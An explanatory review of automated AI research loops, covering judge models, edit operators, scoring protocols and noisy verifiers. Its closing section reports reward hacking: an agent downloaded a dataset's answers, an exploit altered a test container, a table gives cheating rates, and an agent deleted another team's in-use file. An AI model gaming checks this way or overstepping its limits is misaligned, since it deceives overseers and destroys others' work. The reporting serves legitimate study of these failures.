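The default prompt contains a lot of help, including the best known total of the radii, 2.635, as a number to beat. It also includes advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, a warning that a regular hexagonal pattern may fail near the sides of the square, and the names of the optimization routines that can compute the best radii once the centers are in place. All three runs with this prompt reached the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, compared with one run with the minimal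 prompt.

Three runs per prompt is very few. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would still succeed one time in five. The experiment also changes all the hints at once, so we can't tell from it whether the target, the geometry or the choice of routine mattered most. I still expect the routine to matter, since it does part of the search.

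Gideoni and colleagues caution that if only one of the systems being compared has expert advice in its prompt, it may look like a more efficient search algorithm when it merely had better instructions. For this reason, they gave every method the same minimal prompts in their main experiments.

### Predicting which idea will work

A loop wastes most of its compute on changes that it later reverts. Asking a model to judge an idea is far cheaper than a training run, so a loop could save a lot if the model could recognize weak ideas in advance. Ji and Ding's method, Rehearse, adds a prediction step between the proposal and the run:

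1. The model proposes several changes, five in their experiments. Each comes with a description, a hypothesis about why it should help and a plan for the code.
2. A judge model compares the changes in pairs. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, because language models tend to favor the option they read first.
3. A change earns a vote only if the judge prefers it both times. If the two verdicts disagree, neither change gets a vote.
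4. The loop runs the change with the most votes and records whether it worked.

Five changes make ten pairs, so each round needs 20 calls to the judge, two per pair. The judge also receives a few past attempts similar to the changes being compared, each summarized in one line that gives the change and its outcome.

To measure the judge separately from the loop, Ji and Ding built a test from the AutoSOTA logs. It contains 296 pairs of changes to the same version of a program. In each pair, only one change improved the score, so random guessing would be right half the time. Where the judge gave a consistent verdict, it was right on 79.5% of the pairs without seeing any past attempts and 84.2% when shown similar ones. It was worse at ranking two changes that had both worked, at 67.4% without past attempts and 74.1% with them.

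Accuracy without past attempts is much lower late in a run, when the loop has already accepted at least three changes. Ji and Ding call this drop the "confidence cliff". The table covers all 366 pairs in their test, including 70 in which both changes worked.

| Stage | What the judge sees of the past | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nothing | 76% | 82.8% |
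| Late | Nothing | 85% | 56.9% |
| Late | The full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| Late | A summary of the history | 78% | 80.9% |
| Late | A few similar attempts | 77% | 83.5% |

A judge with no history gets about 63 of 100 early pairs right and 13 wrong, and it gives no verdict on the rest. Of 100 late pairs, it gets 48 right and 37 wrong, so it gives verdicts more often on late pairs, where they are less reliable.

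Late pairs may be harder, since the remaining gains are small and the changes differ in kind from early ones. Ji and Ding acknowledge that their data can't separate these causes. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that sees similar past attempts does well on the same late pairs, using information that the judge without history lacks.

When Ji and Ding removed the hypothesis and the implementation plan from each change, late accuracy fell from 83.5% to 70.2%. However, a separate model, not the AutoSOTA agents, had written those hypotheses afterwards, without seeing the outcomes. The result therefore shows that a plausible explanation and a plan help a judge, but not whether the original agent had the right reason.

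Adding the recorded reason why an attempt failed had the opposite effect, lowering late accuracy to 80.6%, and to 54.8% on the decisions where such a reason was present. This may be because the reasons were often wrong. The log reliably records that a change failed, but the cause it gives is usually a guess.

Ji and Ding then ran complete loops. On Karpathy's training task, with 30 minutes per experiment and 100 experiments per run, they compared four versions over five runs each:

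| What the loop does each round | Average improvement over the start |
|---|---|
| Proposes one idea and runs it | 7.1% |
| Proposes several and runs the first | 6.9% |
| Proposes several and runs the judge's choice | 8.4% |
| Same, and the judge sees similar past attempts | 10.7% |

Generating more ideas did not help without a way to choose among them. The full method also beat the plain loop on image classification (2.85% against 2.10%) and cut a forecasting model's error by 54.0%, against 40.1% for the plain loop. These figures come from the same scores the loops used for selection, so the winner's curse may inflate all of them. The comparison also counts only training runs and leaves out the extra model calls, which use compute too.

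Choosing between planned changes is harder than choosing between finished scripts. An earlier system, ForeAgent, chooses between finished scripts, and according to Ji and Ding, it showed that filtering candidates this way can make a search more efficient.

An idea can also achieve its purpose but break something else. Lin and colleagues tested how well an agent predicts both outcomes. GPT-5.4 edited a scaffold for 89 command-line tasks and, before each evaluation, listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the predicted fixes came true, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. Of the predicted breakages, 11.8% came true, compared with 5.6% for random predictions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent knows what it is fixing but has almost no ability to foresee what it will break.

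The contrast depends on the baseline. The published rates imply that about six tasks improved in a typical round and about five got worse, and that the random predictions drew from all 89 tasks. But the agent knows which tasks are failing, and only those can be fixed. The scaffold passed 70–77% of the tasks, so roughly 20 to 27 were failing at any time, and a random pick from among them would be right about a quarter of the time. A random pick from the passing tasks would predict a breakage correctly about 8% of the time. By this rough standard, the agent beats chance by something like a third to a half in both cases. (Tasks that pass on some attempts and fail on others blur the count.)

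The absolute numbers for breakages are poor on any baseline. The agent foresaw 11% of them, or about one every two rounds.

Lin and colleagues also found that the agent's new system prompt, though it looked sensible, did not help when used alone. The full final scaffold raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Adding only the agent's notes from past tasks to the original scaffold raised the rate to 75.3%, while adding only the new prompt lowered it to 67.4%. That drop amounts to two tasks and could be noise, but the result provides no evidence that the prompt's 79 lines of general advice helped.

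### Writing the hypotheses down

Most loops leave the agent's reasons scattered through its logs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) try to make them explicit with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses during research. The agent registers each hypothesis as a separate entry, with a testable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. After an experiment, it attaches the result as evidence and states a new probability.

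The software lets the agent change a probability only when it attaches evidence, and for computed results the agent must first certify that the method was sound. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only after testing them. The log keeps every step, and nobody can overwrite an entry.

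Takahara and Mizoguchi tried this on materials science. The agent had to determine which crystal structure a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts for each compound in a family, and why. In one task, the agent gave a textbook electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then tried other explanations and ended with a rule based mainly on differences in electric charge. A reader can follow these steps in the log, which would be difficult with an ordinary transcript.

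The protocol changes how an agent records its work. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared an agent using the protocol with one that made plans, carried them out and revised them, running each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating stated beliefs. The agent with the protocol regularly moved from evidence to a new probability and then to a verdict. The definitions partly guarantee this difference, because attaching evidence that changes a probability counts as a belief update. The comparison covers only the kinds of steps the agents took, so it doesn't show that the protocol leads to better explanations.

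The probabilities may also be unreliable, because the agent makes them up and judges whether its own evidence is sound. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have been confident only when it was right, or that it may not have tested its favorites hard enough. They also cite an analysis of other agents' transcripts, which found that agents ignored evidence in about two thirds of the transcripts and revised a refuted belief only about a quarter of the time.

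None of this establishes that the agent chooses its next experiment because of the hypothesis it wrote. It might choose the experiment for other reasons and write a hypothesis to match. Hypotheses and experiments can also become disconnected. In one run with the older model GPT-4.1, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran its computations, but it never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

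Researchers could directly test whether a registered hypothesis affects the agent's next experiment by replacing it with one from another run and leaving everything else alone. If the agent still chose the same experiment, the hypothesis had not affected its choice.

Artifact loops would suit such a test because they already have a score. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes one candidate, HypoExplore, which turns each hypothesis about the design of an image-recognition network into code, runs it and stores the evidence under that hypothesis. Running HypoExplore with the real evidence, with evidence shuffled between hypotheses and with no hypotheses would show how much its progress depends on having the right reasons.

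## Turning an idea into a working edit

The loop's operators turn ideas into working edits. An edit can be as simple as changing one constant to halve a batch size. But moving slow layers onto a faster code path may require changes to several functions, and a mistake in any of them can crash the run or spoil the score without raising an error.

### Draft, debug, improve, combine

AIDE has three operators that call a language model, and Toledo and colleagues added a fourth, which combines two scripts.

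| Operator | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The task and a summary of earlier attempts | A plan of three to five sentences and a complete script |
| Debug | A script that crashed, with its error message | A short diagnosis and a repaired script |
| Improve | A working script and a summary of earlier attempts | A plan for one measurable change and a script that contains it |
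| Combine | Two scripts | One script with useful parts of both |

A Kaggle competition starts without any code, so AIDE has to draft. Autoresearch starts from a working script and can do without that operator.

In their version of the operators, Toledo and colleagues changed which earlier attempts the model sees. When drafting or improving, it sees only the other scripts made from the same parent, which should push it toward a different change. When debugging, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs to that script, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then make it again.

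Combining is the most contested of the four. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that it works for short programs but is brittle for training code, where the data loading, network, loss and optimizer all depend on one another. If one script feeds its network three image channels and the other feeds eleven, copying the network from one to the other breaks the result. The paper doesn't measure how often combined scripts fail. Its own system also allows combining, but the system's instructions reserve it for when at least two branches have decent scores and several single-parent attempts have stalled.

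An operator can return a whole new file, as AIDE's do, or a patch that replaces one passage. Ning and colleagues required patches, giving their agents a tool to replace text in the training script but none to write new files. The script was about 42,000 bytes long, so an agent rewriting it to change one constant would have had to reproduce roughly 10,000 tokens without error. Before submitting, an agent could check the syntax in milliseconds and verify that the packed result stayed under the task's size limit.

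A patch leaves the rest of the file alone, which makes it easier to connect a change in score to a change in code. A rewrite makes it easier to reorganize a program, but the model may also alter other lines, and the score then reflects all the changes together. Neither study compares the two formats on the same task, so we can't tell from them how much the format alone matters.

### One attempt or a working session

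Toledo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AIDE's operators limited its performance more than its search policy did, because rewriting the operators raised its medal rate while changing only the search policy did little. With the new operators, the search policy made some difference, as the best one won medals in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 45.5% for hill climbing. The new operators also prompted the model to reason at length and roughly doubled the text it generated, so some of the gain may come from using more computation on each edit.

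All of these operators are single-turn. The model gets one prompt and writes one script, which it can't run before submitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), a Meta system built by several of the researchers who worked on the 2025 study, replaced these operators with interactive agents. For each edit, an agent reasons, runs a Python or shell command and reads the output, repeating this until it submits a script. It can inspect the data, try a change on a small scale and fix a crash within one attempt. AIRA2 runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own GPU. They start from one parent 85% of the time and combine two parents otherwise. A separate program scores the submitted scripts using labels the agents can't see.

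The benchmark, MLE-bench-30, consists of 30 past Kaggle competitions: five easy, twenty of medium difficulty and five hard. The main measure is the percentile rank, which places the agent on the competition's original leaderboard. If the leaderboard has N entries and the agent would have finished in position R, its percentile rank is

$$P = \frac{N - R}{N - 1} \times 100$$

Finishing 101st of 1,001 gives a percentile rank of 90. Medal rates are a coarser measure, because an agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile in a hard competition still wins no medal.

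Hambardzumyan and colleagues then put single-turn operators back into AIRA2 and left the rest unchanged. Both versions used Gemini 3.0 Pro and ran three times on each competition.

| Hours of search | Interactive agents | Single-turn operators | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 3.2 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 73.7 | 2.3 |

They conclude that single-turn operators are inefficient but don't limit the score the loop can eventually reach. A single-turn operator can't respond to an error message itself, but the loop passes the message to the next attempt, so debugging happens over several rounds. After 72 hours, the single-turn version scored higher than the interactive version had after 24 hours.

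The evidence for a shrinking gap is weaker than it looks in the table. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if the two versions were independent samples, the gap at 3 hours would be only about as large as its own standard error. But both versions were tested on the same competitions, and much of that error probably comes from differences between competitions, which cancel out in a paired comparison. We can't tell from the published errors how much cancels.

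Gains also get harder near the top of a leaderboard, so good systems end up with closer scores. As a share of the points the single-turn version still needed to reach 100, the gap shrinks more slowly, from 12% at 3 hours to 9% at 72 hours. The comparison also gives both versions equal time rather than equal model calls, and an interactive agent makes many more calls per edit.

In another AIRA2 experiment, the gap widened over time instead. When every agent had to start each attempt from scratch, with no parent script, the system scored 5.2 points below the full version at 3 hours and 10.8 points below it at 72 hours. So as the run went on, having earlier versions to build on mattered more and the type of operator mattered less.

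This is compatible with the 2025 finding, because Toledo and colleagues compared ways of choosing a parent, while this experiment removed parents altogether. Toledo's agents also had only 24 hours on one GPU, so each wasted attempt used a larger share of the run. The bottleneck in the operators may therefore partly reflect a small budget. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that noisy scoring may have hidden real differences between the search policies in the earlier study.

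### Bad idea or bad code

A drop in score doesn't show whether the idea was poor or the code implemented it badly, for example with a bug or an unsuitable learning rate.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 30% of an agent's ideas are good and it implements an idea correctly half the time. Only a good idea with correct code raises the score. After a failure, the probability that the idea was good is

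$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

If the code were correct 90% of the time, the same failure would leave only a 0.04 probability that the idea is good. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence against an idea when the coder is unreliable.

Even so, retrying the same idea without further information would succeed only about 9% of the time (0.18 × 0.5), compared with 15% for a new idea, so a loop that has only scores should try a new idea. But if the log shows that the code was at fault, the failure is no evidence against the idea. A second attempt is then at least as promising as a new idea, and probably more so, because the agent now knows what to fix.

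ARTS, a system Juneja and colleagues built in June 2026, makes this diagnosis an explicit step and uses two models. The *scientist*, OpenAI's o3, reads the code and logs of earlier experiments, chooses a version to build on and describes one experiment in words, but may not write code. The *executor*, Gemini 3 Flash, writes and runs the code until it gets a valid score or uses up its allowed actions. It is instructed to implement the hypothesis as given, because without that rule it substituted its own ideas.

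If a version scores more than 20% below its parent, the scientist has to inspect it and label the failure "idea-wrong" or "implementation-wrong". If the label is "implementation-wrong", the scientist must try the same kind of change in the next experiment and correct the instructions to the executor.

A clear example comes from a competition to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs. The first attempt retrained a large pretrained network, ConvNeXt, and scored exactly 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. In the log, the training loss fell while the validation score stayed at 0. The scientist concluded that a high learning rate had erased what the network had learned in pretraining, so it gave every image the same grade. The next version kept the same architecture but trained only the final layer first, then the whole network at a much lower learning rate,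 and scored 0.92.

A second example, finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, is harder to interpret. A version that used eleven slices of the scan instead of three scored only 0.165, and the log showed that the script had set aside no validation data. ARTS kept the approach, repaired the split and later reached 0.575. But the biggest jump, to 0.479, came when it also added a second scroll fragment to the training data, so the result doesn't show that the extra slices helped.

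Juneja and colleagues report that ARTS scored best among the automated methods on 16 of 22 tasks. That comparison can't show whether separating reasoning from coding helps, because ARTS used o3 to choose its experiments, while the competing methods used Gemini 3 Flash for both reasoning and coding. The paper's component tests don't isolate the effect of the failure label either.

Keeping the scientist fixed and changing the executor is a better test of how much the code matters. On a language-modeling task, the normalized score ranged from 0.20 with the weakest executor to 0.72 with the strongest, where 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result. On the scroll task it ranged from −0.16 to 0.30. How good a scientist appears can therefore depend heavily on its executor, though the executor also affects which ideas come next, because the scientist's later ideas depend on earlier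 results.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (also June 2026) describes Arbor, which makes a similar split but uses Claude Opus 4.6 for both roles. A long-running coordinator chooses the hypotheses and starts a fresh executor for each one in a separate copy of the code, so a broken experiment can't damage the incumbent or another experiment. The executor makes the smallest edit that carries out the hypothesis, runs it and fixes its own mistakes. It may not change the hypothesis when the score stalls, because any later score would be evidence about a different idea.

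The executor must also check that the new code ran. If an edit adds a new loss function but never switches it on, the script will run normally and score the same as before, and the loop will wrongly record that the loss function doesn't help.

The same confusion can also make an idea look better than it is. Juneja and colleagues found that MLEvolve, an evolutionary system they tested, sometimes attributed a maze-solving program's performance to memory of earlier steps even though the code still used a network without memory.

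### How often edits fail

*FML-bench* gives the most comparable failure rates, because all six of its agents used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same editor. The editor makes one model call per edit and has no debugging loop. A step counts as valid if the run doesn't crash, time out or break one of the task's rules. Each agent did three runs of 100 steps on every task.

Of the six agents, AIDE had the highest share of valid steps, at 89%. Autoresearch had 82%, and AI Scientist v2, a tree-search agent, had the lowest, at 73%. On average, about one step in five produced nothing usable. Yet AI Scientist v2 had the best average result, and across all 324 runs the share of valid steps was not significantly correlated with final performance (rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.12).

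The waiting-time formula suggests why. An edit has to run before it can improve anything, so the chance p that a proposal helps is the chance r that it runs times the chance q that a running edit is an improvement:

$$p = r \times q$$

Raising r from 0.73 to 0.89 shortens the average wait for an improvement by about 17%. Differences in q can easily be larger, so an agent that tries more ambitious changes may crash more often and still find improvements sooner.

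Failures were far more common in the training-recipe study by Ning and colleagues. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 produced edits that the agents kept, 592 ran properly but did not improve on the incumbent, and 560 (47%) were ineligible. Many of the ineligible trials had working code that broke a limit. One task was to train an image classifier as fast as possible while keeping its accuracy at 96% or more, and 81 of its 97 trials missed that threshold. In another task, the starting script already used nearly all of the ten minutes allowed for evaluation, and 19% of the first 200 trials exceeded that limit.

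Crashes could be repetitive. In a control run with one general-purpose agent, 32 of 200 trials failed the checks before training, all while trying variations on the same optimizer edit. These failures used no GPU time but still counted toward the 200 trials. To discourage this, the system adds the most specific error line from a crashed run, and where in the script the error occurred, to the next prompt.

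Some ineligible trials were close to being improvements. One added a term to the loss and got a better score, but exceeded the 16-megabyte limit by 2,056 bytes. A later trial kept the new term, saved the bytes elsewhere and became the incumbent. In the image task, a fast script reached 95.956% accuracy, just under the threshold. Shortening its learning-rate warm-up raised accuracy to 96.008%, which counted as a success, but the margin is so small that a rerun might fall below the threshold.

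Repair loops can make broken code a minor problem by the end of a long run. Arbor and two simplified versions of it attempted the 22 Kaggle competitions that Toledo and colleagues had used. One version had no hypothesis tree, and the other didn't pass lessons up the tree. All three systems produced a valid final submission in every attempt, but their medal rates ranged from 55% to 82%.

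## Running the experiment and scoring the result

Once an edit runs without crashing, the verifier scores it. The loop acts on this score, s(x), which can differ from the true quality, f(x), that the user cares about. How they differ depends on the kind of verifier.

### Exact checks, samples and proxies

An exact check computes the true quality directly. In the circle-packing problem, the candidate program outputs the centers and radii of 26 circles. The verifier confirms that every circle lies inside the square and that none overlap, then adds up the radii. If the total is 2.635, then 2.635 is achievable, and rerunning the check will give the same total. The only error is a small one from rounding. The checker has to ignore overlaps below some tiny size, so a search can raise its total slightly by letting circles overlap by that amount.

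A score from a sample measures quality on a limited number of cases. VibeTraining-Bench scored its bug-fixing agent on 150 bugs, but a useful agent has to fix bugs in general. A different 150 would have given a different score. A second attempt at the same 150 might also have given a different score, because a language model's output is partly random.

A proxy is an easier measurement that should rise and fall with true quality. Autoresearch's five-minute training runs are proxies for longer ones. Scoring the resulting models on ten times as much text would give a more precise measure of their quality after five minutes of training, but it wouldn't show how good they would be after a week.

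| Verifier | Example | What separates score from true quality | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Sum of the radii in a valid packing | Rounding | A stricter tolerance |
| Sample | Accuracy on a set of questions | Luck in the questions and the answers | More questions, more repeats |
| Proxy | Loss after five minutes of training | The score measures something else | Tests at full scale |

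Many verifiers are mixtures. Autoresearch's score is a proxy that the verifier computes on a sample of text. Software tests give a definite pass or fail, but they cover only some of what a good program has to do. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) cites a review by the evaluation group METR of 296 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

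### The error of an accuracy score

For a sample, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose an artifact answers each question correctly with probability f, and the verifier uses n independent questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and f, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

With f = 0.7, this gives:

| Questions | Standard error | Range of 95% of scores | Typical gap between two equally good versions |
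|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.5 points | 48–92% | 16.2 points |
| 64 | 5.7 points | 59–81% | 8.1 points |
| 256 | 2.9 points | 64–76% | 4.1 points |

Four times as many questions only halve the error. Getting it down to one point takes 2,100 questions.

The last column assumes that each version gets its own questions. If both answer the same ones, only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If two equally good versions differ in this way on 10% of questions, the typical gap between their scores on a 64-question test is 4.0 points instead of 8.1.

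Many loops use very small samples. For example, Alonso and colleagues used a loop modeled on autoresearch to improve TDAD, a tool that tells a coding agent which existing tests its change might break. They scored each version by how many of ten SWE-bench tasks a coding agent solved with it. Each task was therefore worth ten percentage points, and at a solve rate of 60% the standard error is 15 points.

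Alonso and colleagues report that the loop, which used a fixed set of ten tasks, raised the solve rate from 12% to 60%. Since 12% of ten is not a whole number, the starting figure probably comes from a different set. On 25 other tasks, the agent solved 8 with the improved tool and 6 without it (32% against 24%). The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting to the ten tasks, but point out that the accepted changes were structural, such as cutting the agent's instructions from 107 lines to 20.

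### Whether short-run gains carry over

The best-known evidence on proxies comes from Karpathy's two-day run, which produced 20 changes that together gave a larger model an 11% speed-up. At least some of the gain carried over, but we can't tell from one combined figure how many of the changes helped. A few may account for the whole speed-up, while others did nothing or some harm. The larger model was also still fairly small.

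According to Kahn, Karpathy expects the big laboratories to tune small models this way and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". They would retest the surviving ideas at each size. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, also tried autoresearch overnight and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. His figure is for the model he was tuning, so it isn't evidence about larger ones.

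Some gains can be expected to fade in longer runs, because a five-minute score favors changes that speed up early learning. For example, halving the batch size helps when there is time for only a few updates. In a run of several days, updates are no longer scarce, and the extra noise from smaller batches may become a disadvantage.

A short run can also make a good idea look bad. In a Kaggle competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, one of AIRA2's agents trained the network to predict the atoms' electric charges as well, and the score got worse. The next agent read the log and noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and that the loss was still falling when it stopped. It trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal, and later versions won gold. Because the model was larger too, the improvement doesn't prove that predicting charges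 helped, but it does show that the first score was not a good reason to drop the idea.

The opposite error occurred in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026). Agents wrote solvers for 3-SAT, a puzzle in which many variables must be set to true or false so that every one of a long list of three-part conditions holds. Large puzzles take a long time to run, so one score was based on curves fitted to solving times on smaller puzzles and extended to 2,000 variables.

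That score ranked one solver second among 414, although no one had run it on puzzles with more than 320 variables. Its times on small puzzles fit a smooth curve almost perfectly, and extending the curve predicted fast times on larger ones. A solver that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables ranked sixth. The second-ranked solver might have done well on large puzzles too, but its rank was based entirely on extrapolation.

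### AIRA2's scoring protocol

In AIDE and similar systems, each script splits the data itself and reports its own score. When one script scores higher than another, it may be better, or it may have drawn an easier split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2's protocol to remove this ambiguity:

1. Before the search starts, the system divides the labeled data at random into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a validation set (10%). Every candidate in every run uses the same division.
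2. The agents see the labels of the training set only.
3. When an agent submits a script, a separate program runs it in a separate container and scores it on the search set. The agent receives the score and nothing else.
4. When the search ends, the system picks its final answer by the scores on the validation set, which had no influence on the search.
5. The chosen script makes predictions for the competition's own test set, without retraining on the 20% of the data held back.

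Scoring every script on the same data split removes the split's effect from the comparison. Write the score of script x as s(x) = f(x) + b + e, where f(x) is the script's true performance, b is the amount the split raises or lowers the score, and e is everything else. With a shared split, b cancels when the loop compares two scores. If each script draws its own split, b varies between scripts, and the loop tends to keep those that drew easy splits.

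Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the benefit of the protocol at 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The averages in their main results are slightly further apart:

| Hours of search | With the protocol | With self-reported scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

By either count, this effect is much larger than that of interactive agents, which added 2 to 6 points in the same system. The measurement also understates the effect, because the protocol leaves the agents with a fifth less training data.

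Most of the gap is already there after three hours, so preventing a late decline can account for only a small part of the protocol's benefit. Between 24 and 72 hours, the version with self-reported scores lost only half a point on average, with a standard error above four, and its medal rate rose by one point.

### Overfitting or inconsistent scores

Toledo and colleagues had earlier found that agents' results on the test set got worse as the search went on, and they attributed this late decline to overfitting. On their account, a loop that scores scripts on the same validation data hundreds of times ends up with scripts that suit those data in particular. They also calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 points higher if someone had picked the final script by its test score.

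That calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because picking scripts by test score favors those that got lucky on the test set. Part of the difference would exist even if no script had overfitted.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame inconsistent scoring rather than overfitting. Scripts chosen by their search-set scores kept doing better on the test set as the hours passed, when they should have done worse if AIRA2 had overfitted its search set. Choosing by the untouched validation set made hardly any difference, and choosing by the test set would have added only about four percentile points after 24 hours.

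This is good evidence that AIRA2 doesn't overfit much in 72 hours. It is weaker evidence about the older systems, because the protocol both made the scores consistent and hid the labels from the agents. An agent that receives only a score has far less to overfit to than one that can read the labels, so hiding them may have prevented overfitting that occurred before. One could test this by fixing the split but leaving all labels visible. If the decline returned, overfitting would be the likely cause.

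Both explanations lead to the same practical advice, except that making the final choice on separate data seems to matter least. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that overfitting may still become a problem when agents get more compute.

### How noise picked the wrong scaffolds

In an experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, every search method they tried failed because the scores were noisy. The artifact was a scaffold, in this case a series of calls to the small model GPT-4.1-nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The search methods were two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, and best-of-N with 50 candidates.

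Evaluating one scaffold costs between $1 and $10, so researchers tend to keep the tests small. Gideoni and colleagues ran each scaffold three times on the 2024 questions during the search, then used the 2025 questions for the final test. For comparison, they also wrote a scaffold by hand that runs the model on the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

All three search methods chose scaffolds that did worse on the 2025 questions than this majority vote. The scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while the majority vote's fell by only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the 5-point drop they all shared. The scaffolds' additional drop suggests that chance had raised their 2024 scores.

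When Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, the scaffolds were less accurate than they had been during the search. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from best-of-N in any single run, so neither was clearly better.

For a majority vote on the 2025 questions, reducing the standard deviation to half a point takes more than 60 evaluations of each question, over 20 times the usual three. By the square-root rule, three evaluations leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Repeats average out only the randomness in the model's answers, so the result still depends on the particular questions in the competition.

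Averages can also mislead when a scaffold's score varies widely between runs. Gideoni and colleagues imagine one scaffold that always gets 20% of the questions right and another that gets 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. They recommend choosing the scaffold most likely to beat all its rivals in a single run. That suits someone who will run the scaffold once, but the scaffold with the higher average is still the better choice for getting the most correct answers over many runs.

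### Evaluation cascades

A cascade makes careful scoring affordable by giving every candidate a cheap test and only the best ones an expensive test. If the cheap test costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of candidates moves on, the average cost per candidate is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose every scaffold gets three evaluations and the best fifth get ten more. The average is 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 evaluations per scaffold, half as many as giving every scaffold ten. Gideoni and colleagues also estimate that re-evaluating the top fifth halves the number of evaluations. With a cascade and their new way of comparing scaffolds, best-of-N found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones but only did about as well as a hand-written majority vote over ten answers.

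The cheap test will discard some good candidates. If it loses 30% of the real improvements but the loop can afford twice as many candidates, the loop still finds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many improvements for the same money. At these costs, a cascade is worthwhile unless the cheap test loses more than half of them. (This leaves out the cost of writing the extra candidates.)

The 3-SAT solvers went through three levels of testing. All of them ran on puzzles of up to 640 variables, with a nominal limit of one minute. Roughly the better half moved on to puzzles of up to 1,280 variables with a five-minute limit, and the very best to 2,560 variables with a half-hour limit. In the TDAD loop, the first level was the tool's own software tests. If an edit failed them, the loop reverted it without running the benchmark.

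Cascades are riskier when the quick first test is a proxy for the full evaluation rather than a random sample of it. A small random sample rejects some good candidates by chance, so a similar idea may pass in a later round. But a short training run consistently rejects changes that slow learning at first and give better results later, and running more rounds doesn't correct this.

### High scores without the work

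Some scores are wrong because the evaluation code has a bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw scripts whose bugs produced a perfect validation score on any data. If a loop keeps the candidate with the best score, one such bug stops all further improvement, because no correctly scored candidate can beat a perfect score.

Bugs also occur in verifiers that experts have checked. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the record of SWE-bench. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution. A cleaned-up version kept 500 tasks, and a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong patches. In another case, an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on three benchmarks, because the tests ran inside a container the agent could modify.

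An agent can also exploit such gaps. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The agent needs no ill intent, because searching for higher scores can turn up shortcuts that raise them.

AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of the 20 machine-learning tasks in AIRS-Bench. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code behind all 11 results and judged only 6 to be clean. In the worst case, a task about questions on financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including the answers, from the internet and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, while the previous record was 0.78. In two debatable cases, both tasks on sentence pairs, the agent chose models that had already been trained on very similar tasks. This gives an unfair advantage over the earlier record, but it might be exactly what a user wants.

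Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
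| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed the space, so the agent had succeeded by the obvious measure.

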